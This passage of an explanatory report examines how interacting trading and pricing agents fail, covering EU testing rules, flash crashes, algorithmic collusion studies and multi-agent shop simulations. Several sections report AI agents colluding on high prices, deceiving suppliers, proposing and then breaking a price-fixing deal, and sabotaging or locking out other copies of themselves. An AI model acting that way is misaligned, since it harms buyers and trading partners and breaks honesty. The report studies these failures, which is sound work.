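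RTS 6 defines a firm's live environment as including traders' software and hardware, the connection to the exchange, market data, databases and risk controls. Other firms' programs enter only through the market data. The exchange's test facility must be strictly separate from the live market or open only outside trading hours, because a faulty test could otherwise cause real losses. A firm testing there will therefore encounter programs that react to its own only if the exchange simulates them or other members happen to be testing at the same time.

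An exchange is well placed to run a system test because it sees every order and could build simulated traders from its own records. RTS 7 allows this but does not require it. But firms treat their algorithms as trade secrets, and a simulated trader may miss the behaviour that matters.

### What ESMA's briefing of February 2026 adds

ESMA, the EU's financial markets supervisor, published a briefing on algorithmic trading on 26 February 2026 (ESMA, 2026). National authorities had been applying the rules differently, and the briefing sets out what they should expect from firms on testing, governance, pre-trade controls and algorithms bought from outside suppliers. It also briefly discusses artificial intelligence.

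The clearest additions concern when to retest. *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, a summary by the law firm Linklaters, says the briefing lists kinds of material change after which retesting would be good practice. *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, describes a material change as one that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. Firms must approve each change and record it with a timestamp, and those with highly complex algorithms may need more extensive tests than those with simple ones.

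This makes it harder for a firm to change an algorithm gradually without anyone checking the result. However, the trigger is a change in the firm's own algorithm. Another firm's update can raise the gain of a shared loop from 0.8 to 1.2, and the first firm has no reason to retest because it changed nothing.

The briefing also calls for stress tests at twice the firm's highest trading volume in the previous six months. Linklaters notes that RTS 6 already required this. These capacity tests show whether a firm's systems can process that many orders and trades without failing.

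The fund's program from 2010 would probably have passed a test with twice the usual volume. It would have tried to sell twice as many contracts, as its rule required, and the tester would have concluded that it coped well with a busy market. The test would have revealed the danger only if it had included simulated traders who resold what the program sold, so that the program itself caused part of the extra volume.

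### Pre-trade controls and the Nordic flash crash of 2022

RTS 6 also requires controls that act while an algorithm is running. *surveilling for disorderly trading* (2018), a blog post summarising the rules, lists limits on the price, value and volume of orders, on how often a firm sends messages to the exchange, and on how often a strategy executes. Staff must monitor trading in real time, and the firm must have a kill function that can cancel all its outstanding orders at once.

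A crash on 2 May 2022 shows what such controls are for. European shares fell, most sharply in the Nordic markets, after a trader at Citigroup in London made a typing error. The FCA, which regulates conduct in British financial markets, found that the trader had meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but created one worth $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to a trading algorithm designed to sell it in portions over the rest of the day, and the algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the sale stopped.

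The algorithm followed its instruction, as the fund's program had in 2010. But the instruction was wrong from the start, which explains this crash without a feedback loop. A firm limit of $1 billion on any basket would have blocked the whole mistaken order while still allowing one 17 times as large as the trader intended. Citigroup's controls stopped more than half of the mistaken order, which suggests that the fault lay in how the company had set them up. Free Malaysia Today's *Citi fined £62mil after UK trader triggered 2022 flash crash* (2024) reports that the FCA also found the company's real-time monitoring ineffective.

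The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority also fined it £33.9 million, partly for breaking the authority's rule on algorithmic trading (*Final Notice*, 2024).

The same controls would have done much less in 2010. The fund intended to sell $4.1 billion of contracts, and its program divided the sale into small orders that limits on the size or price of a single order would not have blocked. A limit on how often a strategy executes might have slowed the fast traders' reselling, but each firm sets that limit to suit its own business, and a high-frequency trader's business is to trade very often.

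### Trading halts and price bands

An exchange can interrupt a feedback loop without knowing which programs are in it. American regulators took this approach within weeks of the 2010 crash. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, told the Senate hearing about a rule that would stop trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% or more within five minutes. The rule began with companies in the S&P 500 and soon covered about 1,000 companies and some exchange-traded funds. By October, Berman said, it had halted trading in about a dozen shares.

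The United States already had halts for the whole market, but none took effect on 6 May because the market did not fall far enough. The E-mini's limit of half a per cent was much tighter and paused trading in time. Each product needs its own limit, because one that tight could let ordinary news stop trading in a share that often moves 2% in a minute. A limit that is too loose lets the loop do its damage before trading stops.

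Halts also work better when they apply everywhere at once, because nobody then has to trade in a market that others have just left. On 6 May each trading firm had its own pause, and as firms stopped at different moments, the rest were left to trade with fewer and fewer buyers. Berman compared that afternoon to a stadium in which half the spectators stand and half sit, so that nobody sees properly.

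A price band is milder than a halt because trading can continue inside the band, so a price can recover by itself. Under limit-up/limit-down, the version Berman favoured, trades can take place only within a set distance of a recent price. This prevents trades at penny stub quotes, which lie far outside the band. In the EU, RTS 7 requires venues to have mechanisms for managing volatility and lets them cancel trades if those mechanisms malfunction.

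These measures work against a typing error, a spoofer or a loop because they respond only to the price. Berman warned that, for the same reason, a price band treats the symptom and not necessarily the cause. A halt does not change any program's rule, so if the same programs return and no new buyers have appeared, the gain is as high as before and the price can start falling again. The E-mini recovered because buyers appeared.

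Halts and bands also depend on an operator that every order passes through. A manufacturer and its supplier deal with each other directly, so one of them would have to set any equivalent limit.

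## Rival pricing programs that settle on high prices without a crash

Trading halts and price bands take effect when a price moves too far too fast. Pricing agents can also harm buyers by settling on nearly steady prices well above the level that competition would produce. Unlike the price of the fly book, these prices are low enough for people to pay, so the sellers profit and may see no reason to look for a fault.

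When rival pricing programs settle on high prices, economists call it algorithmic collusion. In ordinary collusion, sellers agree to keep prices high, which competition law forbids. In tacit collusion, they reach much the same result without an agreement, because each expects the others to answer any price cut with their own. When Reid and colleagues describe AI agents as "colluding", they mean a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without implying that the agents intend anything.

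### Pricing software at German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence from a working market. It studied how pricing software affected German petrol stations' margins. Since 2013, stations have had to report every price change as it happens to a federal agency, which passes the prices on to apps and car navigation systems. This helps drivers find cheap petrol, but it also lets a pricing program follow every rival's prices.

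Software that learns from the results of its own prices became widely available in Germany in 2017. Harrington (2024) names a2i Systems as a supplier whose product many stations adopted. Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the study, summarise the version that the journal accepted in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023). They report that the developers say a large majority of customers let the software run without human intervention.

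Companies rarely disclose what pricing technology they use, so in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* (2022), the same researchers, Assad, Clark and colleagues, inferred adoption from four kinds of behaviour: how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each one, they found the week with the strongest statistical evidence of a sudden change. They classed a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes occurred in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were starting to promote the software.

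Adopters might have earned more anyway, for example because they had better managers, so the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's head office can make adoption cheaper for all its stations, but its decision is unlikely to depend on conditions at any one of them. Differences in margins that follow the brand's decision are therefore better evidence of the software's effect.

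On average, adoption raised a station's margin (the difference between its retail and wholesale prices) by about 15%. The effect depended on nearby competition.

| Stations in the local market | Which of them adopted | Effect on margins |
|---|---|---|
| One | The only station | No increase |
| Two or three | Some | No increase |
| Two or three | All | Up by almost 40% |

The pattern suggests that the software changed how stations competed. If it had only become better at predicting demand or following wholesale prices, stations without rivals should have benefited too. Where every station had adopted the software, a station became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow a price increase.

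### What a trial at one station would miss

Suppose a petrol company had tried the software at one station with no local rival before buying it for the rest. The station's average margin would probably have stayed the same. The study's working paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), found that the highest prices at such stations fell, so the trial might even have suggested that the software was good for drivers.

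With one rival that did not use the software, the average margin would again have stayed the same. It would have risen only after the rival adopted the software too. In the working paper, margins started to rise about a year after both stations in a market had adopted it, so a six-month trial at both stations could also have missed the effect.

A single adopter had no effect, so the petrol company also could not have scaled up its trial result the way a buyer in the constructed parts market could.

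A component test with a scripted rival might not have raised concern either. When the scripted rival cuts its price, the software immediately cuts its own, which looks like vigorous competition. Clark and Ershov propose that regulators test pricing programs in simulated scenarios and flag any that respond to price cuts in ways that keep prices high. Such a test can reveal the response, but whether prices stay high also depends on what the rival's program has learned to predict.

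### How far the petrol evidence goes

The study's main weakness is that the researchers had to infer which stations used the software. Random errors in classifying stations would tend to blur the contrast between markets with one adopter and markets with two, not create it. A more serious problem would be if something else had changed at both stations at once. For example, if two managers had stopped undercutting each other, both stations' pricing would have changed and their margins would have risen. The comparison by brand reduces this concern, and so does the delay of about a year before margins rose, since such a change should have raised them at once.

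The estimates also changed as the study developed. The working paper used three kinds of behaviour instead of four, classed about 30% of stations as adopters, and put the average increase in margins at 9%. MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), a notice for a talk by Ershov, puts the increase at 30% instead of almost 40% in markets where every station had adopted. The pattern is the same in every version, so it is more reliable than any single percentage.

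It is also unknown whether neighbouring stations bought the same software. Clark and Ershov point out that a program used by several rivals could collect data from all of them and coordinate their prices. The high margins would then come from one supplier's system rather than from separate agents reacting to one another.

Pricing software can also raise prices without collusion in the traditional sense. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay model sellers whose software responds to rivals at different speeds. If one seller adopts faster software, every seller's price can rise, because the slower sellers know it will respond quickly to whatever they do. A trial at one company could therefore detect this effect. The petrol study found no such effect with a single adopter, but Brown and MacKay's explanation may fit other markets better.

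### How a price cut stops being profitable

A simulation published in 2020 by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had already shown how programs could learn to keep prices high. The programs used Q-learning, an older method in which a program estimates the long-run profit from each price in each situation. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another at random, and corrects its estimates based on the results. The programs could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to cooperate. According to Lee's summary in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), they learned to respond to a price cut with low prices of their own, which economists call a punishment, and then return to the high price.

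Their simulated market shows why this works. Two firms sell similar products that cost $1 each to make. Each customer buys from one firm or from neither, and the first firm's share of customers is

e^((2 − *p*₁) ÷ 0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − *p*₁) ÷ 0.25) + e^((2 − *p*₂) ÷ 0.25) + 1]

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two prices. The competitive price, at which neither firm can gain by changing its price alone, is $1.47. The monopoly price, which gives the two firms the highest combined profit, is $1.92.

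At the monopoly price, each firm earns $33.80 per 100 customers. If one firm cuts its price to $1.66, it earns $41.20 in that round and the other earns $20. If both then charge the competitive price for one round, each earns $22.30. Over the two rounds, the firm that cut its price earns $63.50, compared with $67.60 if it had kept the monopoly price. One round of punishment is therefore enough to make the cut unprofitable. Both firms benefit from returning to the high price afterwards, since a longer price war would also be costly for the punishing firm.

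One common objection to this result is that Q-learning takes too long. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) lists the long and costly training among the reasons companies might not use such programs, along with how easily competitors could exploit them.

The other objection is that high prices can also result from insufficient exploration, as research cited by Lee shows. Programs may stop trying lower prices before discovering that these would earn more. Buyers pay just as much in this case, but the remedy differs. A company could correct poor exploration in its own program and would have a reason to, because a lower price would earn it more.

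### Language-model agents in the same market

Language models don't need this kind of training period, because they have already learned from large amounts of text. Fish and colleagues put two agents based on GPT-4 in the same simulated market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profit for up to 100 past rounds, but not the demand formula. It also wrote plans and insights for its next turn. The prompt told it to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation or retaliation.

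The researchers first tested five models, each as the only seller in a market, which was in effect a component test. GPT-4 came close to the best price within 100 rounds in all three runs, and none of the other four models did so in any run. The researchers therefore chose GPT-4 for the main experiment.

They ran the two-firm market 21 times with each of two prompts. In the first, they repeated that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability. In the second, they pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually sells more of the product. Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts, but they were higher with the first, sometimes above the monopoly level, and profits were close to those of a monopoly. With the second, the average price was $1.69, about 15% above the competitive price.

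The agents' written plans suggest one reason. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such plans affected prices, the researchers returned to early rounds of the finished games, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and asked the agent for a new price. The new prices were about 4 cents higher on average. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by about the same amount.

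The loop between the agents was stable. With the first prompt, a price 10 cents above its usual level in one round was still about 4.8 cents above it in the next, and a rival's price 10 cents above its own usual level added about 1 cent. If both prices are disturbed equally, these averages imply that 59% of the disturbance remains after one round and 7% after five. A system test that raised a price by 1% and checked whether it returned would probably pass. To notice that prices were too high, the tester would need to know the competitive price, which is easy to calculate in this simulation but seldom known in a real market.

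Sensitivity to the prompt makes it hard to predict what would happen in practice, since companies write their own instructions and usually keep them private. It casts less doubt on the basic result, because neither prompt produced competitive prices. A third prompt, which told the agents to prefer earlier profit to later profit, should have made price cuts more attractive, but it left the average price almost unchanged. Asking a model about its behaviour is no substitute for testing it. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said no.

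In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using only the first prompt. Over 21 runs, the average price was $1.79 and the median was $1.72, so high prices are not limited to early models. Average profit was 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, which is lower than one might expect from the average price. They acknowledge that their market is simple and that they tested only one length of game.

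### When the agents or their information differ

Real competitors are unlikely to use identical agents with identical instructions. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much such differences matter, using agents based on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They ran each setup ten times for up to 1,000 rounds, and ended a run early if the agents' prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds.

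They expected two differences in particular to weaken collusion. Let *D* be a seller's profit in the round when it undercuts, *C* its profit when both prices are high, and *N* its profit when both are competitive. Suppose the rival notices a price cut with probability *ρ*, and both then charge the competitive price forever. Undercutting does not pay if

*δ* ≥ (*D* − *C*) ÷ [*D* − *C* + *ρ*(*C* − *N*)]

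where *δ* is how much the seller values profit in the next round relative to profit now. With the profits in the example above and a rival that notices every cut, *δ* must be at least 0.39. If the rival notices only one cut in ten, it must be at least 0.87. A seller that ignores the future, or whose rival cannot see its prices, therefore has more reason to undercut.

| Agents | Average price | Above the competitive price |
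|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents (*δ* = 0.95) | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one that considers only current profit (*δ* = 0) | $1.62 | 10% |
| One that sees the other's past prices, one that does not | $1.58 | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | $1.58 | 8% |
| Two patient agents, one with a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% |

The two patient agents took 195 rounds on average to meet the stopping rule, including the 100 rounds of similar prices that it required. Petrol stations that change prices several times a day could complete that many rounds in a few weeks.

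The first two differences reduced prices, but by less than the theory predicts. According to the formula, one agent with *δ* = 0 should bring both prices down to the competitive level, yet they stayed 10% above it. Using a smaller model for one agent hardly reduced the price, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

Keppo and colleagues also report that collusion fades as more sellers join, but their percentages exaggerate this because they compare every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price is lower with more sellers, so the benchmark should be too. The last column of the next table shows the increase over the corrected benchmark, calculated with the same demand formula and assuming that the other market settings did not change.

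| Patient agents | Average price | Above $1.47, as reported | Competitive price for that number of sellers | Above that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% |

With three agents, the average price was almost exactly the monopoly price for three sellers. Prices fall when there are more than three sellers, and five agents never settled on a common price within 1,000 rounds. But with five, buyers still paid noticeably more than the competitive price.

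Lee tested a broader mix of models in October 2026. The experiment ran markets of four sellers with 11 combinations of low-cost models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Each combination had 20 runs of 200 rounds. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude agents earned 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, Gemini agents 72% and DeepSeek agents 24%. GPT agents earned none of it, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away.

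Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Across all combinations, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than single-model markets, although the market with one agent of each model was significantly less collusive. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than the single-model markets of the agents in them, because Gemini both started and settled at the highest prices. Two GPT agents among the four were enough to stop any market from settling.

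A company therefore cannot judge the risk by looking only at its own agent, or assume that the risk goes away if a competitor uses a different model. But these experiments used small or inexpensive models, and GPT-5.2 is no longer among the strongest, so the results may differ for the best models of late 2026.

### Whether high prices are a failure for the sellers

A seller that told its agent to maximise profit might regard high, stable prices as a success. The harm falls mainly on buyers. In Lee's market, 98% of customers buy something at the competitive price of $1.33, but only 76% do at the monopoly price of $2.05. The higher price leaves 22% of customers without a product they would have bought at the lower one, and those who still buy pay 72 cents more.

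This is still an interaction failure, since each agent meets its specification. But the specification covers only the seller's interests, so the result would pass even a thorough system test unless somebody added a requirement to protect buyers. If the buyer is another company, its procurement agent may treat the high price as the market price.

High prices can hurt sellers too. Lee's GPT agents charged more than a monopoly would, without earning more than competitive sellers. In that market, four sellers would make the same profit at about $2.71 as at the competitive price of $1.33, but only 19% of customers would buy at the higher price. In the mixed markets, Gemini did most to raise the price but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which charged a few cents less and won more customers.

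Sellers also face legal uncertainty. Clark and Ershov write that a company that adopts pricing software independently would not break competition law in most countries, even if prices rise as a result. But a US Justice Department official warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance" in a May 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote.

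## Markets and shops run by several language-model agents

The agents in those pricing experiments only set prices. A general-purpose language model can also forecast, bargain, pay wages and run a shop, so its owner does not have to write a rule for each situation. But researchers cannot read its response to a price increase from an exponent, as they could for the constructed procurement agent. They have to run such agents together and measure how they respond. Some of the responses they measured were far too weak to cause a runaway.

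### Forecasts that move the price

In 2009, Heemeijer and colleagues published a laboratory experiment in which groups of six people forecast the price of a good over 50 rounds. del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, repeated it with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in place of the people. Each agent saw past prices and its own past forecasts, but not the other agents'. It earned more the closer its forecast was to the price, and nothing if it missed by 7 euros or more.

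Apart from a small random term, the average of the six forecasts sets the price, by one of two formulas:

- positive feedback: price = (20 ÷ 21) × (average forecast + 3)
- negative feedback: price = (20 ÷ 21) × (123 − average forecast)

The first formula models a share market, where people who expect a higher price buy now and push the price up. The second models a farm market, where growers who expect a higher price produce more, and the extra supply pushes the price down. Both formulas give a price of 60 if everyone forecasts 60. If everyone forecasts 70, the first gives 69.5, so the forecast looks almost right, and the second gives 50.5.

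Positive feedback in this sense is not enough for a runaway. If every agent simply forecasts the latest price again, the gap from 60 shrinks by about 5% a round in both markets, although in the second it also switches sides each time. The outcome depends on how far the agents expect a trend to continue. Suppose all six forecast

latest price + *β* × (latest price − previous price)

In the positive-feedback market, people's average *β* was 0.67. Under a forecasting rule with that value, a price 1 euro too high climbs to about 2 euros too high and then returns to 60 euros. The same rule would destabilise the negative-feedback market, where the price would be 1.6 euros too low, then 3.2 too high, then 6.1 too low, each swing almost twice the last.

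Neither the people nor the language models made that mistake. Both followed trends when feedback was positive and mostly ignored them when it was negative. That is an advantage over a fixed rule, but the researchers had told the agents the market type in advance. A procurement agent would have to infer the market type from its own orders and prices.

| | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
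| Positive feedback | Large swings around 60, which sometimes settle | Large, slower swings that do not settle | Settles quickly, slightly above 60 |
| Negative feedback | Settles within about 10 rounds | Settles after about 25 rounds | Settles after 10 to 15 rounds |

Each entry describes three markets, and for the language models the researchers picked the settings that seemed to match people best. One setting that mattered a great deal was how much of their earlier reasoning the agents kept. All the agents saw the full price history, but they kept the reasoning behind only their last one, three or five forecasts. GPT-4's prices settled when it kept the reasoning for three or more forecasts and failed to settle in either market when it kept the reasoning for one. A company might well shorten an agent's memory to save money without expecting this to make a price unstable.

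One GPT-3.5 market produced a bubble. In round 39, an agent wrote that it expected the price to rise further but entered a forecast 2.5 euros below its previous one. The price stopped rising, and the other agents gradually lowered their forecasts too. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute the low forecast to randomness in the model's output, so the price seems to have stopped rising by chance, not because any agent recognised that it was too high.

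The researchers ran these models in March and April 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how today's models would forecast. They found that the models' strategies varied less than people's did.

### A town whose prices hardly moved

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulates Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal, with 100 language-model agents. The agents work shifts, buy food and talk to one another, and those that own businesses can set prices and wages. The software records every payment, so the researchers could trace where money went. Most runs lasted two simulated weeks and used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model.

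The researchers varied how many tourists arrived. The table compares average results from runs with few tourists and runs with many, with eight or nine runs in each group.

| | 0.5 tourists an hour | 6 tourists an hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses with any sales, out of 762 | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per business with sales (rupees) | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
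| Wages paid (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Menu items whose price changed | 0.27% | 0.32% | no significant difference |

With twelve times as many tourists, more businesses made sales and each sold more. But owners left almost every price unchanged and paid about the same wages, so wages fell from 90% of revenue to 20%. These were separate runs with steady arrivals, so they do not show how the agents would react to a surge that began halfway through a run.

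Because the pricing response was so close to zero, the loop gain would also have been close to zero, and even a procurement agent that bought heavily whenever prices rose could not have started a runaway feedback loop. But the weak response also meant that agents working in busy restaurants earned no more than those in quiet ones, and that customers could not tell from prices which goods were in demand.

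Buyers also responded weakly. The researchers gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents, who still held 96.7% of it 13 days later. Human households typically spend between a fifth and a half of a windfall.

It is unclear how much of this comes from the language model. In a typical run, agents changed a price only about 18 times in some 28,000 actions. But every menu item started with a price that stayed the same until an owner changed it, and Regmi and colleagues could not separate the effect of this design from that of the agents' own choices. They also did not test whether reminding owners that they could raise wages would have changed anything.

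Other results suggest that the agents often didn't react to what happened to them. Invitations to talk failed at least 94% of the time, mostly because the platform limited how many conversations an agent could join. The agents kept sending invitations anyway, and in one run they received the same explanatory error message 3,894 times.

Replacing Qwen with another model, gpt-oss-20b, changed every outcome the researchers compared. Median wealth, for example, fell by 23%. Removing the agents' tools for writing and searching notes had no detectable effect, but with only six matched runs, the researchers could have missed a small one.

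The length of the run also affected the conclusion. After two weeks, the agents' ranking by wealth had hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.96 between the first and last rankings, so a tester who stopped then would have wrongly concluded that the economy was static. The correlation fell to 0.83 after 12 weeks and to 0.75 in a single run of 26 weeks.

### Fuller information and fewer trades

Traders can also miss good deals because they know too much about each other. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models in double auctions, in which buyers and sellers name prices at the same time. Each auction has three buyers who each want one unit of a good and three sellers who each have one. Software pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. If the bid is at least as high as the asking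 price, the pair trades at the midpoint. There is only one round, so nobody can revise a price.

The researchers ran the same 30 markets with different amounts of information, using copies of one model for all six roles. With coarse information, each agent saw its own value or cost and how the buyers and sellers ranked. With full information, it also saw everyone's exact values and costs.

| Model | Share of possible gains, coarse information | Share of possible gains, full information |
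|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

With full information, the gains of Opus 5.5's agents fell by about a third. For both Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, the software still formed pairs of buyers and sellers that could have produced more than 99% of the possible gains, but too many bids were below the asking prices.

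Suppose a part is worth $100 to a buyer and costs a seller $60. If neither knows the other's figure, the buyer might bid $90 and the seller ask $70, and they trade at $80. If both know both figures, the seller might ask $95 because the buyer can afford it, and the buyer might bid $65 because the seller would still make a profit. They don't trade, and they lose the $40 gain they could have shared.

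A component test could make the higher asking price look like an improvement. Against a scripted buyer that always bids $100, the seller earns $37.50 by asking $95 and $25 by asking $70. Erdogan and colleagues point out that extra information cannot hurt a perfectly rational agent that decides alone, because it can ignore the information. But when every agent receives the information, each must also cope with how the others use it.

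In this failure, the agents respond to what they expect of one another in a single round, whereas in a runaway a disturbance grows over time. It resembles the case in which two fairness rules blocked a sale, except that here the agents developed incompatible demands from the same instruction to maximise their own gains.

More rounds of bargaining might help agents divide the gain more evenly. In a separate experiment, two agents with full information took turns proposing a price, and the researchers scored each deal from 0 (completely one-sided) to 1 (an equal split). When the limit rose from two messages to six, Opus 5.5's average score in completed deals rose from 0.24 to 0.92. But Grok 4.7's deals stayed lopsided. With six messages, its sellers took 98.7% of the gain if they made the first offer and 17.4% if they did not.

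Hiding information does not always help, either. When agents bartered ten kinds of goods instead of two, nine of the ten models did better with exact values than with rankings, probably because good exchanges were harder to find. Sharing customer demand also reduced costs in the supply-chain games. Knowing how much beer customers want helps every firm plan, but a seller who knows a buyer's limit can also use it to push the price towards that limit.

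The loss also occurred when the agents used different models. The researchers paired Grok 4.3, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 with one another, and all six pairings achieved less in the auctions with full information, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points. However, the researchers used artificial markets chosen for particular features. Their error margins cover differences between markets but not between a model's repeated answers to the same prompt, which varied greatly in the supply-chain games.

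### A shopkeeper agent and its manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small, real shop in the company's San Francisco office, run by an agent based on Anthropic's Claude model. Anthropic set up the shop with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. The agent lost money at first, partly because it gave discounts too readily. In the second phase, Anthropic added a manager agent, which set targets and ruled on the shopkeeper agent's financial requests.

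Discounts fell by about 80%. The manager refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, so customers may have recovered much of what they lost in discounts. Anthropic changed the models, tools and prompts over the same period, so the manager's own effect is hard to isolate. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite the manager.

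The two agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks this is why they had many of the same blind spots. An employee proposed that the shop agree now on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Both agents welcomed the idea, and the manager drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. Another employee then told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts, and the manager cancelled the plan.

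A second agent is a useful check only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose each agent misses one bad deal in five. If their errors are independent, only one bad deal in 25 gets past both, but if they always miss the same deals, the second agent adds nothing. Testing each agent separately would show that it catches 80% of bad deals in either case.

The agents also formed a feedback loop that didn't involve prices. Employees sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the two had exchanged messages all night, each answering the other's praise with more extravagant praise, until they were discussing "eternal transcendence". Anthropic eventually stopped this with firmer prompts. A third agent, which designed and ordered clothing and other branded goods, was more successful, and Anthropic attributes this partly to its clearly separate role.

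### Vending machines in competition

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a simulation in which a language model runs a vending machine business for a year and tries to finish with as much money as possible. In a second version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports results from both versions for the same three models, covering six solo games per model and four joint games.

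| Model | Average final balance alone | Average final balance in competition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

The solo game resembles a component test because no rival reacts to the model's actions. It correctly identified the strongest model, but Grok's lead of about $1,300 over Opus disappeared in competition. Four games are too few to show which of those two is better against rivals. Machines at one location compete for the same customers, so the lower balances are not in themselves a failure.

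The three models did not fix prices with one another, although all of them deceived their suppliers. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes games in which an earlier group, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, did agree on prices. These models could email one another under pseudonyms. According to Reece (2026), who summarises a TechCrunch report, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks costing $1.50 for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. A rival that kept to the agreement would have lost sales by trusting another agent's message, a risk that does not arise when a model runs its machine alone.

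### Whether better models make loops less likely

Better reasoning should help most when something is plainly wrong. A capable model would probably identify a $1.7 million price for a book about flies as an error, which neither bookselling program could do. Some evidence also suggests that newer models get out of conflicts more often. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program in different programming languages, without telling them about one another. Copies of every model tested began to sabotage one another's work. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most of the 120 runs per model ended by force or never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, although in some of these runs one copy had first locked the others out.

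However, spotting an absurd price works like a price ceiling and usually happens late. In the constructed pair, an agent that objected once the price had doubled would have stopped only in week 8. By then it would have bought about 1,700 more parts than the factory needed.

A very capable procurement agent might detect the loop sooner by ordering the planned amount for a week and checking whether the price stopped rising. This test would work if the agent were the supplier's only customer, but not if it were one of many similar buyers, each too small to affect the price noticeably.

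Skill can also make an agent respond more strongly. If a procurement agent becomes better at predicting price increases, it has more reason to buy before they happen. In the constructed pair, this means a larger exponent *b* and a higher loop gain. The auction results hint at the same problem, although two models are too few to establish a trend. With exact values, Opus 5.5 lost about 30 percentage points of the possible gains, while Sonnet 5, from the same developer, lost less than 2.

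Shared models are a separate concern. Anthropic found that copies of one model often make the same choice even when they have many options. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a branch of their code the same name. In another, agents that could not coordinate had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. They wrote programs that retried 30 times a second, and in one run the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests. Retrying that often probably works well for one agent with the queue to itself, but when every agent does it, almost every request fails.

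In the constructed parts market, forward buying could still pass the two-thirds threshold when companies used different purchasing software, if those products ran on the same language model and it reacted to rising prices in the same way. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than its test agents did, because they will have different information and will not all be Claude. In the Beer Game, however, four copies of one jointly trained model did better than four models trained separately.

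Anthropic's most direct comparison of single agents with groups divided the facts about a decision, such as whom to hire, among four agents. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. After discussion, the majority of a group chose correctly in 17% to 36% of runs for most models and in about 85% for Mythos 5. Greater capability removed most of the gap between single agents and groups, but the solo scores did not predict how large that gap would be.

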